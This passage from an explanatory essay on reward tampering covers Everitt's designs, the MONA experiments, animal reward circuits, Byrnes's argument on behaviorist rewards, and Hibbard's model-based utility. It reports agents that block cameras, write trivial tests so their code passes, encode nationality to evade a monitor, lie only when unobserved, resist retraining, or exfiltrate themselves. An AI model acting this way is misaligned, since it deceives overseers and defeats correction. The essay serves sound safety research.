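Which of these agents the designers get may depend on the learning algorithm, even if they never consider the choice. Two standard algorithms are SARSA, which values an action according to what the agent goes on to do, and Q-learning, which values it as if the agent will make the best available choice afterwards. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA naturally take later changes to their own behaviour into account, while Q-learning ignores them.

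### Learning the intended rule

A more ambitious agent would anticipate corrections and want to get things right, but could not steer the corrections. This requires an uninfluenceable learning process, one whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

Direct learning does this by dropping the implemented rule. The agent treats the intended rule as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Suppose it starts by thinking that rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be the goal, and that users report their goals correctly 95% of the time. After hearing from the user, it will be 95% sure that the goal is diamonds, so the visit is worth making. Stepping on a weight tile would give it no evidence about the goal.

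The weak point is the 95% figure, which the designers have to supply because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn from experience how reliable users are. If they set it at 50%, the agent would learn nothing from the user and would ignore every correction. A realistic model of users would also have to cover feedback that the agent has corrupted, which may not resemble the choices of a person sensibly pursuing a goal.

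The counterfactual reward function avoids some of this guesswork. The designers specify a safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts what rule the user would have set if it had followed that policy, and scores its real options by that rule. Its real actions cannot change which rule the user would have set. This method requires the agent to have learned how users update rules, and users to respond to events in the imagined case as they do in the real one. But the agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case, such as one prompted by damage that only the agent's real behaviour caused.

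Under both designs, the agent's only motive concerning the user is to get better information. Designers usually want this, though Everitt and colleagues point out that it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. Both designs can also require a lot of computation, but they let the agent plan for several rules it might later turn out to be serving, which may make it more careful about side effects.

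### When the assumptions fail

The arguments for agents that score by today's rule depend on assumptions about the reward rule, which correspond to missing arrows in the diagrams.

The rule must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can read it, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. For example, if suppliers could inspect the code of a company's purchasing agent, the agent might adopt a rule that penalises breaking agreements so that they would offer better prices.

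The rule must also be uninformative about how the world works. Otherwise, an agent that plans for its later selves might alter the rule to learn something useful from the user's reaction. The agent that ignores later changes does not need this assumption, since it plans as if its future selves would never observe the later rules.

Finally, the rule must be state-based, meaning that it scores only the state of the world and not later reward rules. If today's rule gave points for having a generous rule tomorrow, the agent would again have a direct reason to make tomorrow's rule generous. Similar conditions apply to the user's feedback in direct learning.

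Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions may not fully hold in practice and recommend judging them case by case. They also assume that the agent maximises the objective in the diagram, so their analysis does not cover a trained network that has picked up some other goal. Protecting the rule does not protect its inputs, and for false inputs they propose basing the reward on what the agent believes instead of what it observes.

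### A rule the agent defends is a rule people cannot correct

The agent that walks around the user has the safer reward rule in one sense, because it would protect that rule from accidents, software faults and vandals as well as from its own later selves. But it cannot tell a vandal from a designer correcting a mistake, because both would replace the rule it currently uses to judge everything. The agent that ignores later changes accepts the designer's correction, but for the same reason it would do nothing to stop the vandal.

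Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the rule from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. When the rule is probably wrong at the start, as in the grid, the case for letting the user change it seems stronger. An agent that defends its rule may also defend it against its designers. If the agent does not care whether its rule changes, designers can still protect the rule with a lock. This brings back isolation, but the lock now only has to keep out other people, since the agent is not trying to open it.

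Under direct learning, the agent welcomes good corrections and ignores bad ones, but it judges which are good using a model of the user that may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest a combination in which the agent learns the intended rule but plans as if nobody will change its learning process. It would then have no motive to stop people from changing that process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the process with one that always returns the current rule.

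### MONA: an agent that optimises one step at a time

Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn their designs into practical algorithms and test them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of diagram to analyse a different approach, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and then tested it in experiments. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

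When a MONA agent chooses an action, chains in its diagram run through the current state, reward and approval, but not through any later state or reward. It therefore has no motive to set up higher rewards for later. By the same reasoning, it has no motive to resist a change to its future reward rule. It may still have a motive to mislead the overseer now. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the unintended reward.

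The main test of tampering uses a toy world called Camera Dropbox, a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives 1 point for each box, loses 0.01 per step, and has at most 50 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. The step penalties total at most 0.5, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will always gain more from the second box than it loses in extra steps.

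Scoring future outcomes by the current reward rule would not help here. That rule rewards the agent for each box throughout, so an agent that scored outcomes this way would leave the rule unchanged but still block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues wrote down the reward they really wanted, which was 1 point for the first box and −1 for any other, and computed the best policy for it. They based the approval score for each action on that policy's expected reward after the action. They then varied how many steps ahead an agent optimised. An agent that optimised a single step did not learn to block the camera, and blocking became more common as the number of steps increased.

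When random errors were added to the approval score, agents had to look further ahead to finish the task, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. The safe range depends on how hard the hack is. In a version with semi-transparent boxes, agents needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and they could look further ahead before they began to cheat. A designer who doesn't know what hacks exist cannot rely on this and would have to choose a cautiously short horizon.

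Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in this world, with ten runs for each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data. With ordinary training, agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, they hacked the reward 0.0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. In another test, MONA removed the hack from an agent that began by using it every time. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

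These are very good results, but the approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly. They show that one-step training can make full use of an excellent overseer, but not how to get one.

Two experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash used less perfect approval. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. After ordinary training, it wrote the same trivial test ten times and then code that passed it without solving the problem. For a sorting task, its test used a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

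In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training beat that limit because it had learned to describe applicants of one nationality more negatively, without triggering the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality. The model trained with MONA scored close to the limit, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

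The protection disappeared when the approval depended on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a frozen copy of a model, let it make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval score. The agent quickly learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the tone affected the frozen model's decisions. An overseer who judges an action by its results can therefore restore the incentive that MONA removes.

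### What MONA costs in capability

An agent trained with MONA does not learn strategies that its overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between Google's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In Go, missing such a move is purely a loss, because the rules define winning exactly. In a task with a flawed reward, nobody can tell whether a strategy that baffles the experts is brilliant or a hack.

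In theory, the performance lost by using MONA has a limit. If the approval score equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent will earn at least as much as the expert. How far it can surpass the expert is an open question. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a podcast interview with one of MONA's developers, Filan suggests measuring this by training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur. Lindner expects useful gains, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they would never have thought of. However, Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of 2025. They see MONA as preparation for agents whose hacks people can no longer detect.

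Filan also raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer usually judges an action by imagining where it will lead. If the overseer foresees an excellent result but not the improper way the agent will reach it, they will reward the first step of a hack. The problem doesn't arise if the overseer foresees both the result and the method, or neither. Lindner replies that an overseer would rarely predict the result so well and miss the method, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might spot the high reward without anyone objecting to its source.

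MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Shorter steps give an agent less room for such tricks, but they also make it rely more on the overseer for foresight. Lindner advises using the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm.

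Heath tested an overseer that was itself a trained model. One small model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval score was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run reported, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that seldom pushes even one box into the hole has little opportunity to be rewarded for two, so the absence of hacking is almost no evidence of how safe a trained overseer would be with a competent agent.

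## Animal brains: reward circuits that thinking cannot rewrite

People cannot decide to find hunger pleasant, or switch off a toothache by concluding that it has served its purpose. The brain therefore has something engineers would like to build, a reward process inside a capable planner that the planner cannot edit by thinking. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, offers an explanation in the essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. Byrnes argues that the human brain runs a kind of reinforcement learning that plans with a world model, and that its reward function centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem, two small regions deep in the brain.

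### Innate circuits and learned concepts

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its outputs are useless at first, and it gradually builds a world model from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies. These circuits control reflexes and basic drives and send the reward signals that train the learning subsystem.

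The genome can't specify which cortical neurons will represent a debt or an admired colleague, so the innate circuits need another way to detect what matters. They can sense a few things directly, though crudely. For example, the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system, picks out motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. For more abstract things, Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. After someone has eaten a certain cake, an assessor can predict a sweet taste from just the thought of it, and the innate circuits respond to that prediction. One assessor estimates how rewarding a thought is overall. Others, perhaps hundreds or thousands, predict particular reactions such as goosebumps or crying.

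If this is right, a thought reaches the innate circuits only as a set of predictions, and argument cannot change how the circuits respond to them. Thinking can still change the predictions. For example, Byrnes cannot cry at will, but can sometimes bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain.

Some of this is well-established neuroscience. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels the prediction errors of reinforcement learning, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the reward it expected. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) points out that whole-brain atlases of the mouse show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as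 the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons but mostly repeats the same types.

Chen and Macosko take this as support for the two-part division. Hundreds of separate innate rules would need hundreds of specialised circuits, while a general learning system can grow by copying one design. Their support is not independent, since they credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and helping during the writing. The cell counts show that the deep regions are specialised, but not that they compute the brain's rewards. The Thought Assessors are still a hypothesis, as is the claim that even compassion and a sense of justice trace back to innate reward circuits. The essay in Asterisk, though sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". In *15. Conclusion*, the last post of the series, Byrnes described its neuroscience as "grand theorizing" and knew of no careful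 analysis that had checked it.

A reward process that resists rewriting also resists correction. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat time their growth by temperature. Because of climate change, the two no longer coincide, Chen and Macosko note, but the caribou still migrate according to day length. Innate drives do change in strength, at puberty for instance, but evolution built in those changes, and the animal does not produce them by reasoning.

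### Electrodes and drugs

These circuits need protection only from the animal's own thinking, and people with instruments can bypass that protection. In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the finding.

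*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains by stepping on a pedal. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five or fewer times an hour after that. With electrodes in the most effective places, they pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour. Some rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to get more stimulation, and they tolerated far more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would tolerate to reach food. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

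Not every site had this effect. With electrodes in the telencephalon, the large front part of the brain that includes the cortex, rats eventually seemed to have had enough. One rat pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours.

Experimenters, not the rats, opened the skull and wired the reward circuits to a pedal, which the rats then used. In the debate over isolation, this is a case where the barrier stopped the agent but not outsiders, and once outsiders had opened it, the agent had no reason to stay away.

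Chen and Macosko cite human patients in whom electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame, extreme generosity or déjà vu. These cases suggest that the deep circuits handle much more than hunger and pain. They do not show whether a person given a pedal to trigger the stimulation would press it to exhaustion.

Addictive drugs can alter the reward signal without surgery. Cocaine acts directly on the brain's dopamine system, which is a form of tampering because the signal then reflects a chemical instead of events in the person's life. Processed sugar is closer to reward gaming. It reaches the tongue in the ordinary way and satisfies an innate preference for calorie-dense food, which served people well when such food was scarce. Chen and Macosko list sugar and drugs together, along with sedentary entertainment and social media, as things that exploit innate drives.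 The difference between tampering and gaming matters to a designer because a better barrier around the reward circuits might keep out cocaine but would do nothing about sugar.

### Why people can know of a shortcut and not want it

Most people know that some drugs produce intense pleasure, yet most of them do not seek out those drugs. According to Byrnes, this is because people, like actor-critic agents, judge plans by a learned value function, which changes mainly through direct experience and very little through hearsay. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, expects that it would cause intense feelings, but feels almost nothing when imagining taking it.

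The behaviour of Olds's rats fits this explanation. They began to search eagerly for the pedal only after the first shock, but once they had learned what it did, they no longer needed a new shock to want it. In a maze with the pedal at the end, the rats' first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day and about 12 seconds on the fourth, although they had received no current overnight.

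Inexperience explains why some people are indifferent to a drug, but some who know a drug well also fight their desire for it. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the examples of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict who takes naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. In effect, they are editing their reward function to agree with their value function, presumably because they have other aims, such as keeping a job or a family, that the drug would wreck. Turner's trash-collecting robot avoided its reward button for much the same reason.

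A simpler explanation is that people are put off by the side effects, including addiction, illness and arrest. A shortcut without side effects might be far more popular, and we cannot rule this out because every real shortcut has them. Addiction also shows that direct experience can overwhelm a person's other aims. Human reluctance is therefore weak reassurance about an AI agent that might stumble on a shortcut during training. Even when reluctance holds, it has a drawback for designers, because an agent that overrides its reward function to protect its existing aims is hard to predict, as Byrnes points out.

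### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

If animals valued things only by past experience, they would never want something they have always disliked. Robinson and Berridge tested this on 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (2013). A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The liquids came whatever the rat did, so the levers were only signals. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

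Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats two drugs that trigger the brain's signals of severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. Within a few seconds of the salt lever first appearing, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest in the sugar lever than before, and still almost none in the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Most rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws while waiting for the salt, as rats do when something tastes good.

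Later that day the rats tasted the strong salt solution again and mostly reacted with pleasure. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less. Their latest taste of the solution had been pleasant, so ordinary learning should have left the lever attractive.

It is common for bodily need to change how pleasant something is. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) gives the examples of food during hunger and warmth in the cold. What is new here is that the signal became attractive before the rats had tasted salt in their new state. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates the pull of a signal each time the animal meets it. They describe this with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Without its term for later events, it amounts to

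current value = learned value + log κ,

where κ stands for the state of the body and brain. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value stands. If the learned value is −2 and sodium shortage raises κ to 55, log κ is about 4 and the current value becomes +2. The equation reproduces the reversal but does not explain why only the salt lever changed. The same κ applied to every signal would have made the sugar lever more attractive too, so something must link the body's need to the particular taste that the lever predicts.

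In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes proposes that the Thought Assessors predict salt whether or not the body needs sodium, but an innate circuit gives that prediction a negative value when the body has enough sodium and a positive value when it is short. Evolution could favor an innate rule because an animal that had to learn it by trial and error might die first. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found a matching pattern in rats' dopamine neurons. Their activity fell when the rats tasted salt at normal sodium levels and rose sharply when they tasted it after sodium depletion. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models the reward as depending on whether a drink moves the body towards or away from its ideal sodium level. In both accounts, the rule can stay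 fixed while the value it assigns to salt reverses.

Rats do not always manage this. Byrnes contrasts the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they did not favour the lever unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suspects that the delay before the reward matters. The salt arrived the instant the lever withdrew, but these rats had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. On this view, predictions of bodily reactions fade over a few seconds, while a general expectation of reward lasts much longer. In a related test, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing a lever for food when they were full, but often did not open the flap.

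Robinson and Berridge emphasize their distinctive lever more, since it could itself become an object of desire. Whichever explanation is right, the recalculation appears to work for a taste that is seconds away and has its own innate circuit. That may be why people don't crave a drug they have never tried. Animals evolved a circuit for salt but none for cocaine, so a prediction of cocaine alone has no innate circuit to activate.

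### Rewards that depend on thoughts

The rats' new interest in the lever depended on what they expected to taste, not on anything they had tasted that day. Most reward functions in AI do not depend on what an agent expects or believes. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the outside world. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied behaviour and avoided talk of thoughts. Behaviorist rewards include video-game scores and the output of a reward model that rates a chatbot's answer. One exception is the curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for encountering things it did not expect, though Byrnes thinks it makes AI systems harder to keep safe.

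Compassion for an absent friend illustrates Byrnes's proposal better. Someone who remembers that a friend abroad is ill may feel distress even though nothing in view has changed. Byrnes proposes that innate circuits detect other people by crude signs such as faces and voices. While those signs are present, a Thought Assessor learns which patterns in the world model go with them. When they are absent, the assessor stops learning but keeps responding, so the thought of the friend can still trigger an innate reaction. If it kept learning, the compassion would fade, because thoughts of an absent friend never coincide with a face or a voice.

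Fear of spiders seems to work similarly. A person who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes does not feel safe, because they still believe the spider is there. The office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes lacks this safeguard, because its reward depends only on what it sees.

Byrnes has no design for giving an AI system something like compassion, and says that nobody yet knows how the human version works. An artificial version would have to read the network's internal states, and whether training on those readings would make the readings unreliable is a separate question.

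### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

Byrnes thinks behaviorist rewards will eventually produce AI systems that act cooperative while looking for chances to misbehave. Suppose overseers punish a system every time they catch it lying. Those punishments are consistent with both "do not lie" and "do not get caught lying." The two rules differ only when a lie goes unnoticed, and then the system keeps whatever it gained by lying.

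Suppose a successful lie earns 1 point and a detected one loses 10. Lying indiscriminately then loses points on average if the overseers catch more than one lie in eleven. But a system that can tell when nobody will notice scores higher than an honest one by lying only then. Byrnes expects training to push motives in that direction. A capable system might then try to smuggle a copy of itself out of the laboratory, because a copy outside with money and computing power would help with almost any goal.

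Byrnes concedes that this is not airtight, since training often fails to find the strategy that earns the most, and then answers a series of objections. One is that developers could set honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and punish any system that takes them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner learns which attempts fail but does not come to prefer prison, so he would still walk out if a riot later left the gates open and the guards dead.

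The comparison with a prisoner is partly circular, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, while an AI system gets many of its wants from training. If developers caught nearly all of its early lies, a system might form a habit of honesty before it could tell a test from a real opportunity. Byrnes answers that no one can catch everything, so the system will learn from experience that it can sometimes gain by breaking rules. Nobody knows how many times it would have to get away with this before it lost the habit of honesty.

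Another objection is that training may favour the motive "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that game-playing systems already learn such exceptions, for instance that the ghosts in *Pac-Man* are dangerous except when they turn blue. This reply seems right when the exception comes up often in training, but it is less convincing when unnoticed lies are rare.

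The researcher Paul Christiano is hopeful about reward functions that become smarter along with the agent. Byrnes reads this as a proposal to have AI assistants help catch misbehaviour. He grants that they might stop a system from moving gradually from flattery to manipulation. But the assistants would still miss some misbehaviour, and the system would still be learning not to get caught. Byrnes also sets aside MONA, the one-step training method, mainly because he doubts how capable such systems could become, which is not an argument that MONA would be unsafe.

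Byrnes's forecast is about systems whose competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. The most obvious objection is that companies already train chatbots on human feedback without producing systems that plot to escape. Byrnes answers that the chatbots of 2025 got most of their abilities from imitating human text, and that reinforcement learning added little and was mostly based on short-term results. Models trained more heavily on tasks with checkable answers had already begun to lie and cheat more, but Byrnes doesn't count their obvious lies as evidence for the forecast, since developers can see those and train them away.

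Rewards alone cannot distinguish honesty from successful concealment, and this is the best-supported part of the argument. Whether a system ends up honest or concealing also depends on what it learned before and on how often concealment earns a reward. Byrnes gives reasons for pessimism about the outcome but no measurements.

### How people get around their social instincts

Human social drives are Byrnes's main evidence that rewards based on thoughts can make an intelligent agent care about others, but the drives don't produce that care in every person or every situation. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have them. The exceptions include sociopaths, who can work out what others feel without being moved by it. Psychologists who try to teach them to care may only make them better at faking it. Even people with ordinary social instincts can understand another mind without sympathy,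 as soldiers and hunters do when they anticipate a target's next move.

The desire for approval is easy to satisfy. Social media supplies more approval than any ancestral group could have, but people can also produce it on their own. Byrnes thinks that people constantly imagine how they would look to friends and people they admire, and that each time they do, they get a small reward, which they feel as pride. Someone who mocks a stranger's unfashionable jeans can enjoy the imagined approval of friends who are not there and may never hear about it.

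Compassion leaves a similar way out. If the thought of someone's suffering is what hurts, a person can relieve the pain either by helping or by thinking about something else.

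## Model-based utility: rewarding what the agent believes, not what it sees

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed computing an agent's reward from its own model of the world, and argued that such an agent would leave the delusion box switched off. This makes reward depend on the agent's thoughts without copying anything as complicated as compassion. The idea came partly from introspection. While writing, Hibbard couldn't see or hear the family dogs, but inferred from the quiet that they were probably resting in the kitchen, and judged how happy they were from that belief. Like the delusion box, a film on television supplies false observations, but viewers use them to update their model of a make-believe world without changing their model of the real one.

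### Learn a model, then score its hidden states

The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history, the full record of its actions and observations. It compares programs that could have produced this history and keeps the one with the highest value of

P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*).

Here *h* is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and *q* is a candidate program. P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would produce those observations in response to those actions, and ρ(*q*) is a starting probability that halves with each extra bit of program length. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1, then P(*h* | *q*) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A longer program has to fit the history much better to be chosen instead.

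The winning program has hidden states, which the agent never sees directly but which explain what it does see. In the second step, a utility function scores those hidden states. The agent cannot be sure which of them occurred, so it averages over the possibilities:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*), summed over every *z*,

where *z* is one possible history of the hidden states. In words, the agent takes each hidden history that could lie behind what it has done and seen, multiplies its score by its probability, and adds up the results.

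Hibbard acknowledged that the available methods needed too much computing power for real-world agents. The first step of his approach has since become common practice. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a class of systems that predict compressed hidden states instead of future camera images, because hidden states usually take less computation and are more useful for planning.

### A robot that tapes over its own camera

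In a hypothetical example, a robot is supposed to put a diamond in a goal area, which it watches through a camera. It currently assigns a probability of 0.3 to a diamond already being there.

An observation-based rule gives a reward of 1 whenever the camera image shows a diamond. Taping a picture of a diamond over the lens guarantees this reward, so fetching a real diamond cannot earn more. A belief-based rule gives a score of 1 to hidden states with a diamond in the goal area and 0 to all others, so Hibbard's formula reduces to the probability that a diamond is there. Fetching a diamond raises this probability to 0.95, because the robot might drop it on the way, while taping a picture over the lens leaves it at 0.3.

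The belief stays put because the robot's model includes what the robot did. With the picture in place, the camera shows a diamond whether or not one is there, so the image has a probability of 1 either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

Now suppose the model left out the taping and treated the image as an ordinary reading. If an uncovered camera shows a diamond 95% of the time when one is present and 1% of the time when none is, the belief jumps to

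(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98,

and taping beats fetching again. Hibbard therefore defines utility over actions as well as observations. The protection is also only as good as the model's account of the tape. A robot that had never learned what a covered lens does could still fool itself.

### Hibbard's two test worlds

Hibbard analyzes two small worlds that include a delusion box. The first has three yes-or-no variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* copies the previous *s*, and *v* copies the previous *r*. The new *s* is true if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was true, except that 1% of the time the result is flipped. The agent sees *s* and *v* but not *r*, and scores 1 whenever one of its action settings matches *r*. It can also switch on the delusion box, which lets it choose its own observations.

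The agent can work out that hidden variables exist. With the box off, its observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps, but two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, too few to record the position in that cycle. When the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached had the box stayed off. Something other than the observations must therefore record the position, so experimenting with the box helps the agent discover the environment the box hides.

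After learning the model, the agent's expected score is the probability it assigns to the more likely value of *r*. While it watches, that probability stays close to 1. With the box on, *r* has a 1% chance of flipping unnoticed at each step, so the probability falls towards 0.5. Plans that use the box therefore score lower.

In the second world, the agent has to predict a variable that it can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. An agent that observes the variable is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 3.5 / 4 = 0.875, while an agent that leaves the box on averages 0.5.

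Both worlds reward correct guesses, and nothing the agent does affects the hidden variables, so the agent's whole task is to find out the truth. For the diamond robot, by contrast, checking the goal area helps only because the result tells it whether it needs to fetch a diamond. A perfect check would raise its belief to 1 with probability 0.3 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.7, so its expected belief would stay at 0.3. The same arithmetic counts against self-delusion, since an agent that updates correctly cannot expect to raise its belief just by choosing what to look at.

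Hibbard points out an exception in a perfectly predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to watch and so would lose nothing by using the box. He also concedes that two examples prove nothing about a broad class of agents.

### Fake diamonds and recoded beliefs

Everitt and colleagues analyse the proposal more generally, using a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent sees only four nearby tiles. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four tiles in view, and stepping on another adds fake rocks. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like small pictures taped to parts of its lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear. The reward rule counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, so the agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

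The fake images do hinder the agent, because it also steers by them. If the reward rule used a separate camera, the agent could fake that camera's images and keep its own view clear, so it would have a stronger motive to tamper.

One remedy is a history-based reward, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed. In this grid, the rule could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, walks right and then stops. A suitable rule exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But anyone who could write such a rule could more easily program the policy itself, so Everitt and colleagues would prefer a rule that detects when the task is finished and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to do it. A history-based reward also does not generally protect against changes to the rule, because the old rule cannot penalise an agent that has already replaced it.

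A belief-based reward, as Hibbard suggested, is computed from the agent's belief state. Observations then matter only because they keep those beliefs accurate. This can work in the grid because the agent starts with an unobstructed view and can remove the fakes later, so tracking the real diamonds' positions helps a model predict future observations.

However, a belief state is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced them. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a diamond is in the goal area. Its model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A rule that uses the first number as the probability of a diamond would then give a reward of 0.9 before retraining and 0.1 afterwards, although neither the world nor the agent's belief has changed. With the new encoding, the rule would reward the agent for keeping diamonds out of the goal area.

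The agent may therefore care what happens to its model. As with changes to the reward rule, this depends on how it plans. An agent that plans for its later selves has a reason to preserve its current model, because a recoded one could lead them to pursue the wrong goal. It might resist retraining that would make its predictions more accurate, unless it could also change the reward rule to match the new model.

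An agent that plans as if it will always use today's model lacks this motive. Everitt and colleagues' argument assumes that the reward rule stays fixed and that the model, like the rule, is private. The agent must also plan as if its later selves will not treat their models as evidence about the world. Under these conditions, no path in the diagram leads from the agent's actions through a future model to a reward. But such an agent would also do nothing to prevent an accidental recoding, so designers would have to refit the reward rule whenever they retrained the model.

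A stable model solves the tampering problem only if the rule interprets belief states correctly. If the rule wrongly classifies some unusual pattern of activity as a diamond in the goal area, the agent can earn reward by producing that pattern. This would be reward gaming rather than tampering, since both the rule and the model would be intact.

A belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based rule could in principle capture any task that a belief-based rule can. The belief state is attractive in practice because it is short and contains everything the agent uses to plan. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to show which kind of rule is easier to build.

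### Finding the diamond in a learned model

Designers must write the utility function before they know what variables the agent's model will contain. In chess they can program the model themselves, but in a completely unknown world they cannot define a model-based utility. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes. Designers know roughly what the physical world contains, so they can supply a specification and have the agent match it to something in its model.

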